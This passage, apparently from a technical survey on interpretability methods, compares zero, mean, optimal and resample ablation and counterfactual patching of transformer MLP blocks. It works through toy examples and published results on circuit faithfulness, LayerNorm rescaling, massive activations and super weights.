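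Peak values do not solve the problem for a whole block. Block 2's most frequent outputs are +3 and −3, and inserting either one makes the model confidently wrong on half the inputs. In a real block with thousands of output coordinates, the coordinates may also never all take their peak values on the same input.

### The reference set and the token positions

A mean is always a mean over some set of prompts, and this set determines what counts as "constant". Suppose $x$ is +1 on 90% of the prompts in the toy. Block 2's mean is then

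$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 2.4,$$

so mean ablation writes a fairly strong "plus" on every prompt, which is right nine times out of ten. The average margin falls from 3 to 1.92, a drop of 1.08 instead of 3. The block does exactly what it did before. Only the balance of answers has changed, and the mean now carries the most common answer. Balancing the correct answers in the reference set prevents this.

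The breadth of the set used to compute the mean also matters. Suppose block 1 writes 3 on prompts for this task and 0 on all other text. Its mean over the task's own prompts is 3, so mean ablation leaves its output on those prompts unchanged. Over general text in which one prompt in a hundred belongs to the task, the mean is 0.03, so mean ablation lowers the output by 2.97, almost as much as zeroing the block does. A mean over a narrow set preserves whatever the block writes on all of the task's prompts, including any signal that identifies the task, so the ablation can't show whether that output matters.

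Papers differ widely in the inputs they average over. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the task itself. Li and Subramani used zeros in their main experiments, then repeated them with averages over the task's corrupted prompts. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* took averages at the last token of grammatical sentences only. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) computed means on one text collection, RedPajama, and inserted them when testing on three others, which guards against a mean that works only on the collection it came from.

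One can also average at each token position separately or over all positions together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pooled the positions of 96 prompts. Separate averages preserve any output the block produces at the same position in every prompt, such as the fifth token, whereas pooling mixes it with the outputs at other positions. Separate averages suit templates in which the same kind of word always appears in the same position, but they can leak information when prompts differ in length. Li and Janson point out that if only one prompt reaches the final position, the mean there is that prompt's own output. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

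The start of the sequence needs separate treatment. Li and Janson's prompts all begin with the same padding token, so each component's output at that position is the same on every prompt. Attention heads may attend to this token when no other token gives a strong signal. Zeroing a block's output there removes no information about the input but may disrupt those heads. Li and Janson leave this position unablated, even under zero ablation.

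### How a constant changes the normalisation

Removing the variation in a block's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream. The final normalisation then divides by a proportionally smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream.

Suppose a stream has two entries. One holds the answer, with value 3. The other comes from an unrelated block, which writes +4 or −4 equally often. The length of the stream is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so dividing by the length gives the answer a strength of $3/5 = 0.6$. The unrelated block's mean output is 0, so mean ablation reduces the length to 3 and raises the answer's strength to $3/3 = 1.0$. The model seems to improve without the block, although the block had no part in the answer and no other component changed its output.

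More generally, let $r$ be everything in the stream apart from this block's output. The average squared length falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\|r + m\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|r + \mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\delta\|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[r \cdot \delta].$$

In the example this is $16 + 0$. The stream can grow only if the block's variation tends to cancel something else in the stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how ablating attention heads changes the divisor in LayerNorm. On the tokens it examined, the divisor was smaller after the ablation in 100% of cases with zeros, 98.75% with means and 90.66% with outputs from other prompts. Dividing by a smaller number can offset part of the damage from an ablation, which is one form of self-repair.

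Rerunning the ablation with the divisor frozen at its value from the intact run fixes this. In the example, the answer then stays at $3/5$, and the drop is correctly zero. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) retains this control for any intervention that deletes something. Its main intervention instead inserts an exaggerated signal of the opposite kind, which lengthens the stream at high enough doses. With the divisor frozen, however, the result is no longer what the model would output with the block missing. Reporting the drop with and without freezing shows how much of it comes from rescaling.

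### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the model have done on this task without the component? Their answer is to search for the best constant. In the notation of the original paper, with $M_A(x, a)$ for the model run on $x$ with component $A$ set to $a$, optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

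$D$ is the set of task prompts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's. In their experiments it is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The argument for this value distinguishes two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes whatever the original output conveyed about the prompt. It can also "spoof" the later layers, by making the prompt look like a different one or by contradicting what other components convey about it. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the deciding component loses its information, the classifier can sensibly give each label 50%, for a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the component takes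 the value for the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The large loss comes from false information, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of the component's importance.

Among all replacements that do not depend on the prompt, $a^*$ gives the smallest expected loss. Random replacements, such as those used in resampling, cannot do better because their expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Replacing the block's output with zeros, the mean or $a^*$ deletes all the information in it, so Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond that of $a^*$ is entirely due to spoofing.

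One study compared six replacements on the indirect-object task, using the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The counterfactual replacement is the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average increase in loss | Optimal ablation's increase as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
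| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On Li and Janson's account, spoofing therefore makes up about nine tenths of a typical component's zero-ablation effect and two thirds of its mean-ablation effect. The low values for optimal ablation are not evidence for the method, because its constant is chosen to minimise this loss. The rank correlation is better evidence, because optimal ablation orders the components more like counterfactual replacement than any other method does, even though it uses no paired prompts. However, this supports optimal ablation only to the extent that counterfactual replacement is a good standard, and Li and Janson argue that spoofing also inflates the effects that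 counterfactual replacement measures.

For the median component, optimal ablation does 88.9% as much damage as counterfactual replacement, but its average damage across components is only 12% as large. A minority of components with large effects must account for most of the gap, and these are the components a sweep is meant to find. Only 12 of the 156 components are MLP blocks, so the table does not show how large the gap is for blocks.

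Li and Janson also compared replacements when ablating many connections at once. They searched for circuits that keep the model's predictions close to the original when every other connection is replaced. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best under counterfactual replacement and 62% lower than the best under mean ablation. They also tested the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand for this task. Under the older replacements, automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. If the researchers understood the task well, the older replacements made their circuit look worse than it was.

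Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, there may be no neutral value to replace its output with. The search may also find a constant that activates a route the intact model does not use for this task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because the model would have to keep spare machinery for such tasks.

The optimal constant also depends on the choice of prompts. In the toy example with 90% positive inputs, the best constant for block 2 under the KL loss is about 1.83, which is less extreme than the mean of 2.4 but still favours the common answer. The mean and the optimum are equal only under restrictive conditions, mainly that the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error. Li and Janson consider most settings far from linear.

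### How much circuit scores move

A circuit test usually keeps the circuit and ablates everything outside it, so distortions from poorly chosen constants can accumulate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure on the manually discovered circuit for the indirect-object task, which had been reported to preserve 87% of GPT-2's logit difference.

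The original test replaced the outputs of whole components with means, except at the token positions that the circuit specifies. Replacing individual connections instead raised the score substantially, and the median was well above 100% when specific token positions were used. Scores were lower when the replacement values were outputs from other prompts rather than means, and when ablation covered every token position. The score rose steadily as more prompts were averaged to compute the mean; the original work used about seven per sentence template. Prompts that mentioned the two names in one order consistently scored higher than those with the other order. On some single prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference, so large errors in both directions were not visible in the average.

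Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One attention head uses its direct connection from the input only to obtain the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing this connection breaks the model, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether finding the positions is part of the task. Three automatic search methods that insert outputs from other inputs had appeared to make mistakes because the reference circuit assumed zeroing. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods' type of ablation, all three recovered it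 perfectly.

Later work has found the same dependence in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) identified circuits by inserting outputs from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them by inserting mean outputs instead. In this test, circuits for a docstring task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits that still scored well with means generally kept most of the model's connections, which fits the idea that distortions add up. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that rank components well when outputs are replaced with those from other prompts do much less well when outputs are replaced with zeros.

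Such comparisons can favour a method merely because its replacement matches the one used in the test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reproduces scores from *MIB* for a gradient-based method on Llama 3.1, once using means as replacements and once using counterfactual values. The version with means did worse in all five comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 is best. *MIB* scores circuits by inserting counterfactual values, so the result does not show that means are worse in general.

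Pruning is a more practical test, because the ablated model has to do the task on its own. García-Carrasco and colleagues went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and permanently replaced every component whose ablation barely changed the predictions with a constant. On a task that involved completing three-letter acronyms, they could remove at most 20% of the parameters (excluding embeddings) before accuracy collapsed when they used zeros. With means, one pruned model was 66% smaller and still got 83.6% right, using 3 attention heads and 6 of the 12 MLP blocks. On a task that involved completing years, they removed 82.77% of the parameters and kept 99.84% accuracy. The prompts in each task had a fixed length and form, so a bias could supply much of the missing blocks' usual output.

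### When each constant is defensible

Zeros suit questions about removal itself, such as whether a block could be pruned or skipped to save compute. They need no reference set, which makes a sweep easy to repeat. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros this way and treats a large effect only as evidence that the component is necessary under complete removal. Zeros also suit questions about everything a behaviour requires. Miller and colleagues recommend them for studies where the indirect-object circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Zero would be a neutral value in a model trained to cope with missing components, but Li and Janson warn that such training encourages redundancy, which would make the model's behaviours harder to locate.

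The mean is the better choice for finding blocks whose output distinguishes one prompt of a narrow task from another, given that the model is already doing the task. A report of the sweep should state which prompts went into the mean, how many there were, how their answers were balanced, and whether positions were averaged separately. Running zeros as well adds only one run per block and prompt. If a block shows a large drop under zeros and almost none under the mean, as block 1 does, it probably supplies something that every prompt in the set needs. This evidence is only suggestive, because setting the output to zero may also do other damage.

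Optimal ablation is worth the extra training when the size of the effect matters, or when the behaviour is too varied for paired prompts. For their circuits, Li and Janson trained a single constant per component for all positions after the first, and it still outperformed position-specific versions of the other methods. Because the constant is fitted to data, one should measure the drop in performance on held-out prompts. A large drop is then stronger evidence than the same drop under zero ablation, because no other constant would have done much better. A small drop shows that a constant can replace the block's output on these prompts, but the intact model may still use the variation in that output.

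## Replacing a block's output with its output on another input

A researcher can replace a block's output with one the block produced on another input, instead of with a constant. In resample ablation, she draws the other input at random from a stated set. In counterfactual replacement, she uses a paired prompt with a different correct answer. For example, she might insert the block's output on "The Louvre is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in". Both methods are kinds of patching, and their names vary between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda give "resample ablation" as another name for patching in general, while *Matryoshka attribution* calls a counterfactual replacement an "interchange intervention".

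In the notation of the sweep, resampling block $l$ on prompt $x$ causes the drop

$$D_l(x) = y(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\Big[\,y\big(x \mid \text{do}(m_l = m_l(x'))\big)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the set from which the researcher draws the other input $x'$. Counterfactual replacement has no average over $Q$, because each $x$ has its own partner.

### Causal scrubbing

Resample ablation comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2022. Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computations, a simpler graph that a person can understand, and a mapping from the simpler graph to the network.

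In one example, each input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and component C supposedly don't matter. If this is right, A's outputs on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are interchangeable, because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. D's outputs are interchangeable too. B's are not, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's output can come from any input.

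The algorithm makes as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis allows. It starts at the network's output and works backwards. For each component that matters under the hypothesis, it draws a new input at random from those that agree with the original on the relevant value, then repeats the process for whatever feeds that component. For the other components, it takes the output on a random input. If the hypothesis is correct, the average loss should stay about the same. An unchanged loss is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than a changed loss is against it, because the test checks only whether certain outputs are interchangeable. Redwood Research acknowledges that some incorrect hypotheses can pass.

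Resampling one MLP block is a simple case, in which the hypothesis is only that this block's output doesn't matter. Redwood Research takes this to mean that the network may need the *kind* of output the block usually produces, but doesn't need the output that belongs to this particular prompt. A random draw from the block's real outputs tests this claim directly, because it preserves their distribution and breaks only the connection with the prompt. A stronger claim would be that the network makes no use of the output at all. In that case one could insert enormous numbers without any effect, but hardly any component would pass such a test.

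### The case for real outputs

A block's real output on another input keeps any unusually large entries that later layers depend on. McGrath and colleagues give this as a reason for calling resampling "probably the most principled" of the four replacements they consider (the others are zeros, the mean, and the output on a noisy copy of the same input). A real output also has its usual length, so the residual stream shrinks less than under mean ablation.

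Resampling also avoids the problem with block 3 in the toy model. Mean ablation of block 2 switched block 3 off, because block 3 responds only when $S$ is +3 or −3. Under resampling, $S$ always has one of these values, so block 3 still responds.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a case where replacing a module's output with its mean can give misleading results. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules has no bearing on the data under study. The mean of the module's output never occurred in training, and inserting it happens to raise the model's predictions. This makes the module appear useful on examples where the predictions were already too high, because the error grows, and harmful on examples where they were too low, because the error shrinks. Using the module's output on randomly drawn inputs avoids both mistakes because the model responds normally to all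 of those outputs.

### Lost information and misleading information

Replacing a block's output with its output on another prompt removes information about the original prompt and adds evidence for the other prompt's answer. The resulting drop in performance includes the effects of both.

The toy model, without block 3, shows how much this can matter. Block 2 writes $3x$, so the margin in favour of the correct answer is always 3. With only two possible answers, the softmax gives the correct one a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

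$$\text{loss} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\text{margin}}\big)$$

Natural logarithms give the loss in units called nats.

| Replacement for block 2's output | Margin | Average margin | Average loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0.049 | – |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| Output on a random input | 3 or −3 | 0 | 1.549 | 1.500 |
| Output on the opposite input | −3 | −3 | 3.049 | 3.000 |

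In the last three rows, block 2 has lost exactly the same information about $x$. When the mean replaces the block's output, the model gives each answer 50%, which is the best it can do without that information, so the 0.645-nat increase in loss is due to the missing information. Any further increase comes from evidence for the wrong answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing accounts for 57% of the total increase under random resampling and almost 79% with the opposite input.

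Mean ablation and random resampling give the same average margin but very different losses, because the loss is a convex function of the margin. Raising the margin from 0 to 3 reduces the loss by only 0.645 nats, since the loss can't fall below zero, while lowering it from 0 to −3 increases the loss by 2.355 nats. Random resampling does each of these half the time, so its average loss is higher than the loss under mean ablation by half the difference, or 0.855 nats.

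The gap widens as the model becomes more confident. If block 2 wrote +10 and −10, replacing its output with the mean would raise the loss by 0.693 nats, the largest increase possible from losing the information behind a two-way choice. Random resampling would raise the loss by about 5 nats, and using the output from the opposite input would raise it by 10. Two blocks that carry the same information can therefore have very different resampling scores if one writes larger vectors.

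*Causal scrubbing* acknowledges this property of the loss in its appendix. It compares scrubbed models with a "randomised loss", found by shuffling the correct labels among the model's outputs, and notes that this is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess with no information. In the toy, the randomised loss is 1.549 and the calibrated guess's loss is 0.693. The paper prefers the higher baseline because causal scrubbing aims to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and a model that guesses confidently at random is not making those guesses. This is reasonable, but one shouldn't combine that baseline with a different replacement. On a scale where 0% is the randomised loss and 100% is the intact model's loss, the toy with block 2 at its mean would score 57%, even though nothing in it would then depend on $x$.

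Using logit difference removes the effect of the curve, but the result can still mislead because it depends on the replacement. The average margin drops by 3 under both the mean and random resampling, but by 6 with the opposite input. Dividing by the range between the clean and corrupted prompts, here from 3 to −3, gives normalised drops of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. A block that scores 0.5 in one study and 1 in another might therefore be doing the same thing in both.

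### Averaging outputs and averaging effects

Mean ablation and resampling both involve averaging over other inputs, but McGrath and colleagues stress that they average different things:

$$\underbrace{y\big(x \mid \text{do}(m_l = \mathbb{E}[m_l(x')])\big)}_{\text{mean ablation}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[y\big(x \mid \text{do}(m_l = m_l(x'))\big)\Big]}_{\text{resample ablation}}$$

Mean ablation averages the block's outputs and runs the model once with that average. Resampling runs the model with each output in turn and averages the results. The two methods give the same result if the metric changes linearly with the block's output, as the margin does in the toy example. They can differ if the metric is nonlinear, like the loss, or if later components respond nonlinearly.

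The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the second possibility with a hypothetical three-module model trained with dropout, which randomly sets components' outputs to zero during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout zeroes M2, M3 takes over and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, replacing its output with the mean has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2's output makes performance significantly worse, because M2 still seems to be working and M3 stays off.

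The appendix calls the example somewhat unrealistic and uses it to argue for resampling, but the better method depends on what one wants to know. Resampling shows that the model relies on M2 when it runs normally. Replacing M2's output with its mean shows that the model could work without M2, which would matter more for pruning. Part of the drop under resampling may come from M2's misleading output rather than from the loss of its correct one.

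### Which inputs to draw from

The drop depends on how often the drawn input has a different answer from the original. If this happens with probability $q$ in the toy, resampling block 2 lowers the average margin by $6q$ and raises the loss by $3q$. For a balanced set, $q$ is 0.5. If 90% of the inputs are positive, two random inputs have different answers only 18% of the time, so the margin falls by 1.08 (the same as with the mean) and the loss rises by 0.54. Drawing only inputs with the same answer produces no drop. McGrath and colleagues observe a milder form of this when the source prompts are badly chosen, as the inserted output can still favour the original answer.

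The same dependence makes the sampling set a useful control. If the replacement outputs come from prompts with the same language and format as the original, language and format can't contribute to the drop. With general text, the drop also includes the loss of whatever the block writes on every prompt of the task, as it does when a mean is taken over general text.

In the toy example, counterfactual replacement does more damage than random resampling, but in real models resampling can do more. In Li and Janson's comparison on GPT-2 small, resampling raised the loss almost twice as much as counterfactual replacement did. Their counterfactual prompts changed only the names, whereas a random prompt could presumably differ in other ways too, and so disrupt more of a component's contribution.

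Mismatched token positions can also cause problems. An MLP block has one output per position, and the usual procedure replaces each output with the one from the same position in the other prompt. If the fifth token names a landmark in one prompt and is a preposition in the other, the inserted vector is one the model actually produced, but for a different kind of word. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by intervening only at the last token, which every prompt has. Their sweep therefore can't detect anything an MLP block does earlier in the prompt, such as at the subject's name.

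### The noise in a single draw

McGrath and colleagues found that resampling reduced the ablated layer's direct effect to about zero when averaged over draws, but that individual draws varied substantially. In the toy example, each draw lowers the margin by either 0 or 6, so one draw per prompt can be a poor estimate of the average drop, which is 3.

Suppose a researcher tests $N$ prompts with $k$ independent draws each. If the true drop varies between prompts with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and the result varies between draws with variance $\sigma_d^2$, the variance of the overall average is

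$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{Nk}.$$

In the toy example, $\sigma_p = 0$ and $\sigma_d = 3$, so 100 prompts with one draw each give a standard error of 0.3, and 15 draws each reduce it to 0.08. For a fixed number of runs, $Nk$, using more prompts with fewer draws each is better because it reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Several draws per prompt are necessary only to measure the effect on individual prompts. Reusing the same few source prompts for every test prompt is a poor way to save effort, because any peculiarity they have affects all the results and doesn't average out.

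Even ablating whole blocks can take many runs. The model in McGrath and colleagues has 32 layers, and their dataset has 1,209 prompts. Replacing each MLP block's output with a constant, one block at a time, would take 38,688 ablated runs. Replacing it with the block's output on 15 sampled inputs per prompt, one input at a time, would take 580,320.

### What two prompts have in common

Replacing a block's output with its output on another prompt preserves any part of the output that is the same on both prompts. Block 1 of the toy model is the extreme case, since swapping its output between inputs changes nothing.

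In a real model, the choice of partner determines what a sweep can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give several examples:

| Prompt | Partner | What the sweep can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | the language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | which fact about the landmark to recall |
| Angela Merkel is the leader of | Joe Biden is the leader of | who the leader is |
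| John and Mary … John … | John and Mary … Alice … | whether a name is repeated |

With the Merkel and Biden prompts, the sweep can't detect components that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country, because those components produce much the same output on both prompts. You therefore can't tell from a small drop whether the model needs such a block. The first pair also has a practical problem, because the Italian sentence may well contain a different number of tokens.

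When two prompts begin with the same text, a block's outputs on that text are exactly the same in both runs, because no position receives information from later ones. If every prompt starts with the same instructions and worked examples, resampling therefore has no effect at those positions. This avoids disrupting the first token, as zero ablation can, but it also means that the sweep does not test how blocks process the instructions.

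### A real output in the wrong run

Every inserted vector is real, but it may be combined with activations that never accompany it on a real input. Suppose another component of the toy writes $x$ to a channel $C$, and a later block multiplies $S$ by $C$. On every real input the product is $3x \cdot x = 3$. If we resample block 2 but leave $C$ alone, the product is −3 half the time. The later block never encountered that value in training, so its response could be anything. In a language model, the inserted output might indicate the Louvre while other components still indicate the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda say only that patching tends to take a model less far from its normal range than zero or mean ablation does.

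A researcher who ablates several blocks together must also decide whether to take all the replacements from the same input. Using one input keeps them consistent with each other. Drawing a separate input for each block tests a more specific hypothesis, which also assumes that the correlations between the blocks don't matter. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes both choices as reasonable, but argues against drawing everything separately, because one can always divide the same network into different parts and get a different test. For example, drawing one input for a whole MLP block keeps its neurons' activations together as they occurred, while drawing one for each neuron may produce a sum that the block never outputs.

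Which components rank highest also depends on whether the rest of the run is clean or corrupted. *Matryoshka attribution* ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by swapping one component's output at a time between paired prompts, for 12 combinations of task and model. To test a ranking, it kept the top components, replaced all the others with their counterfactual outputs, and checked how often the model still preferred the original answer. One score averages this accuracy over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. This score was 0.41 when components were ranked by how much swapping them damaged a clean run, but only 0.06 when they were ranked by how much swapping them restored a corrupted run. On a second measure, the rankings based on restoration did almost no better than a random order.

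This is probably because late components that only pass on the finished answer look sufficient by themselves when a swap restores their clean outputs. In the test, they have to recompute their outputs after earlier components have been corrupted, so the answer never reaches them. Breaking swaps can also be unreliable. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.07, compared with 0.49 for the paper's own method, which learns a ranking by replacing many components at once.

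*Matryoshka attribution* compared its rankings with those of weaker gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of a swap without carrying it out. The rankings clearly disagreed about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. MLP blocks therefore need particular care, and a model has few enough of them that a researcher can usually make the actual swaps.

### Choosing and reporting the sampling set

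Counterfactual replacement is suited to studying one distinction, such as which blocks carry the information that separates Rome from Paris. The partner prompt should match the original in everything else, including the number of tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a narrow contrast makes both directions of patching easier to interpret, because breaking a run usually identifies too many components and restoring a run usually identifies too few. Resampling from a varied set of task prompts is suited to the broader question of whether a block's output has to match the prompt at all. The optimal constant is better than either method for measuring how much information a block supplies, because it adds as little misleading evidence as a constant can.

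To make a resampling result reproducible, a study should name the source set and the token positions, and state how many draws each prompt received and whether several blocks shared a draw. It should also give the proportion of draws with a different correct answer, and ideally the performance drop for same-answer and different-answer draws separately. Same-answer draws cause no drop in the toy example but often will in a real model. That drop comes from other differences between the prompts, or from a mismatch between the inserted output and the rest of the run, since these draws carry no evidence for a wrong answer. Quirke's same-operation control for time arithmetic used the same idea, and a resampling study can include such a control without extra runs if it records the answer to every source prompt.

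## When a large drop does not show that the block does the task

Even with a well-chosen replacement value, ablating a block can cause a large drop when the block doesn't do the task itself. The block may supply something that every behaviour depends on. It may write a few extreme values that the rest of the model relies on. Or the network may be so sensitive at that point that any disturbance harms performance. In all three cases, ablating the block ruins the task and would probably ruin many others.

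### Output that every behaviour needs

The MLP block in layer 0 is the most likely example. Its input at each position is the token's embedding plus the output of one attention layer. If the attention output has little effect on the block, the block's output depends almost entirely on which token is at that position. The block then acts as a second embedding table, with one vector per token. All later layers trained with both tables in place, so removing the second is rather like garbling every word of the prompt. The model would get worse at naming capitals, but also at unrelated tasks such as adding numbers and closing brackets.

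This could explain why the layer 0 MLP block of GPT-2 small came first in the factual-recall ranking in *Beyond Importance*, but the architecture only makes the explanation plausible. To test it, a researcher can average the block's output separately for each token $t$ over many unrelated texts,

$$\mu(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[m_0 \mid \text{token} = t\big],$$

and insert $\mu(t)$ wherever $t$ occurs in the task's prompts. This keeps what the output conveys about the token and removes what it conveys about the context. If the ordinary mean destroys performance and the token averages preserve it, the task needs the block only as a lookup table. Such a table could still hold something specific, since the entry for a landmark might include its city, so the test narrows down what the block does without showing that it is irrelevant to the task. The texts should contain each token many times.

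### A few extreme values

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* defines a value in the residual stream as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence has at most four such values among about 40,000. They occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

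Setting the four massive values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values, as a control, caused no loss. But that control matches only the number of values, not the size of the change, since zeroing a value of 0.2 hardly changes the residual stream. Mean ablation gives better evidence. As the earlier comparison with zero ablation showed, setting the massive values to their means does almost no harm. The model needs these values, but they can't carry the information that determines the answer to a particular prompt.

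Massive values matter largely because they affect attention. In later layers, heads give most of their attention to the tokens with these values, called attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds sinks in the layers after the massive values first appear. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing the layer 0 MLP block's output at the first token only. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers give that token at least 0.3 of their attention on average. After the ablation, none did. The first token's vector, usually at least a hundred times as long as the others, also stayed within twice their length. Removing one vector at one position therefore changed attention throughout the model. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive values in more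 than one stage, so removing a single block's contribution has only part of this effect.

Much of a model's performance can depend on one weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in Llama-7B, in the output matrix of the MLP block in layer 2 (counting from 0). It connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
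|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Zero this weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| Zero the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Zero this weight but restore the extreme value | 50.09% | 720.57 |

The weight has this effect because it multiplies an unusually large activation. Coordinate $j$ of the block's output is a sum over neurons, and when one neuron $k$ has both a very large activation and a very large weight, a single product dominates the sum:

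$$m_j = \sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_{u,j} \approx n_k\, w^{\text{out}}_{k,j}$$

Restoring the extreme value recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in some other way, perhaps through its effect on other tokens.

Without the weight, Llama-7B tends to predict filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Someone who ran a sweep on this prompt alone could find a large drop for the layer 2 block and wrongly conclude that it stores facts about the seasons.

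The two lines of work agree on where the extreme values come from. Yu and colleagues list critical weights that write to coordinate 2533 in Llama2-7B and coordinate 4743 in Llama2-13B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found extreme values in the same coordinates and layers, after adjusting for whether counting starts at 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues' list also includes a critical weight in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. This contradicts their claim that the critical weight is always in an early layer.

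Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked at what triggers the extreme values, which first appear after the second MLP block in LLaMA-3.2-1B. They gave the model sequences of five random tokens and compared the block's inputs. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and less than 2 in every other coordinate, while the other four tokens had values of about 1 or less in coordinate 894. They then gave random vectors directly to the block, which produced massive outputs when a vector's largest entry was in coordinate 894 but not when it was in coordinate 0 or 1742.

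The gated neuron explains how an input of 8.8 can lead to an output in the hundreds. Swish is close to the identity for large positive inputs, so if coordinate $i$ has a large value $v$, both factors of the neuron's activation grow in proportion to it:

$$n_u \approx (v\, w^{\text{gate}}_{u,i})(v\, w^{\text{in}}_{u,i}) = v^2\, w^{\text{gate}}_{u,i}\, w^{\text{in}}_{u,i}$$

This holds for neurons whose gate is open, meaning that $v\, w^{\text{gate}}_{u,i}$ is positive. Mao and colleagues found that almost all of the effect of coordinate 894 goes through neuron 1417, which accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the neurons' squared contributions. They found a coordinate of this kind in all six models they examined. Random tokens and random vectors contain no task, so this block's largest output is not specific to any task.

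It is less clear how many models depend on critical weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights at known critical positions in five models. Perplexity rose sharply in all five, including a 3,663-fold increase in OLMo-1B. In five other models, they chose weights by magnitude alone and measured no effect. They conclude that not every model depends on critical weights, but they may have zeroed the wrong weights, since the critical weight in Llama-7B isn't the largest one. One of the five unaffected models was Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 when *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* zeroed its massive activations.

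Some models still work without their massive values. In the same analysis, zeroing these values raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. The paper found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, so researchers have to test the model they are studying. Mixture-of-experts models may need a similar test, because *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of their experts play a pivotal role.

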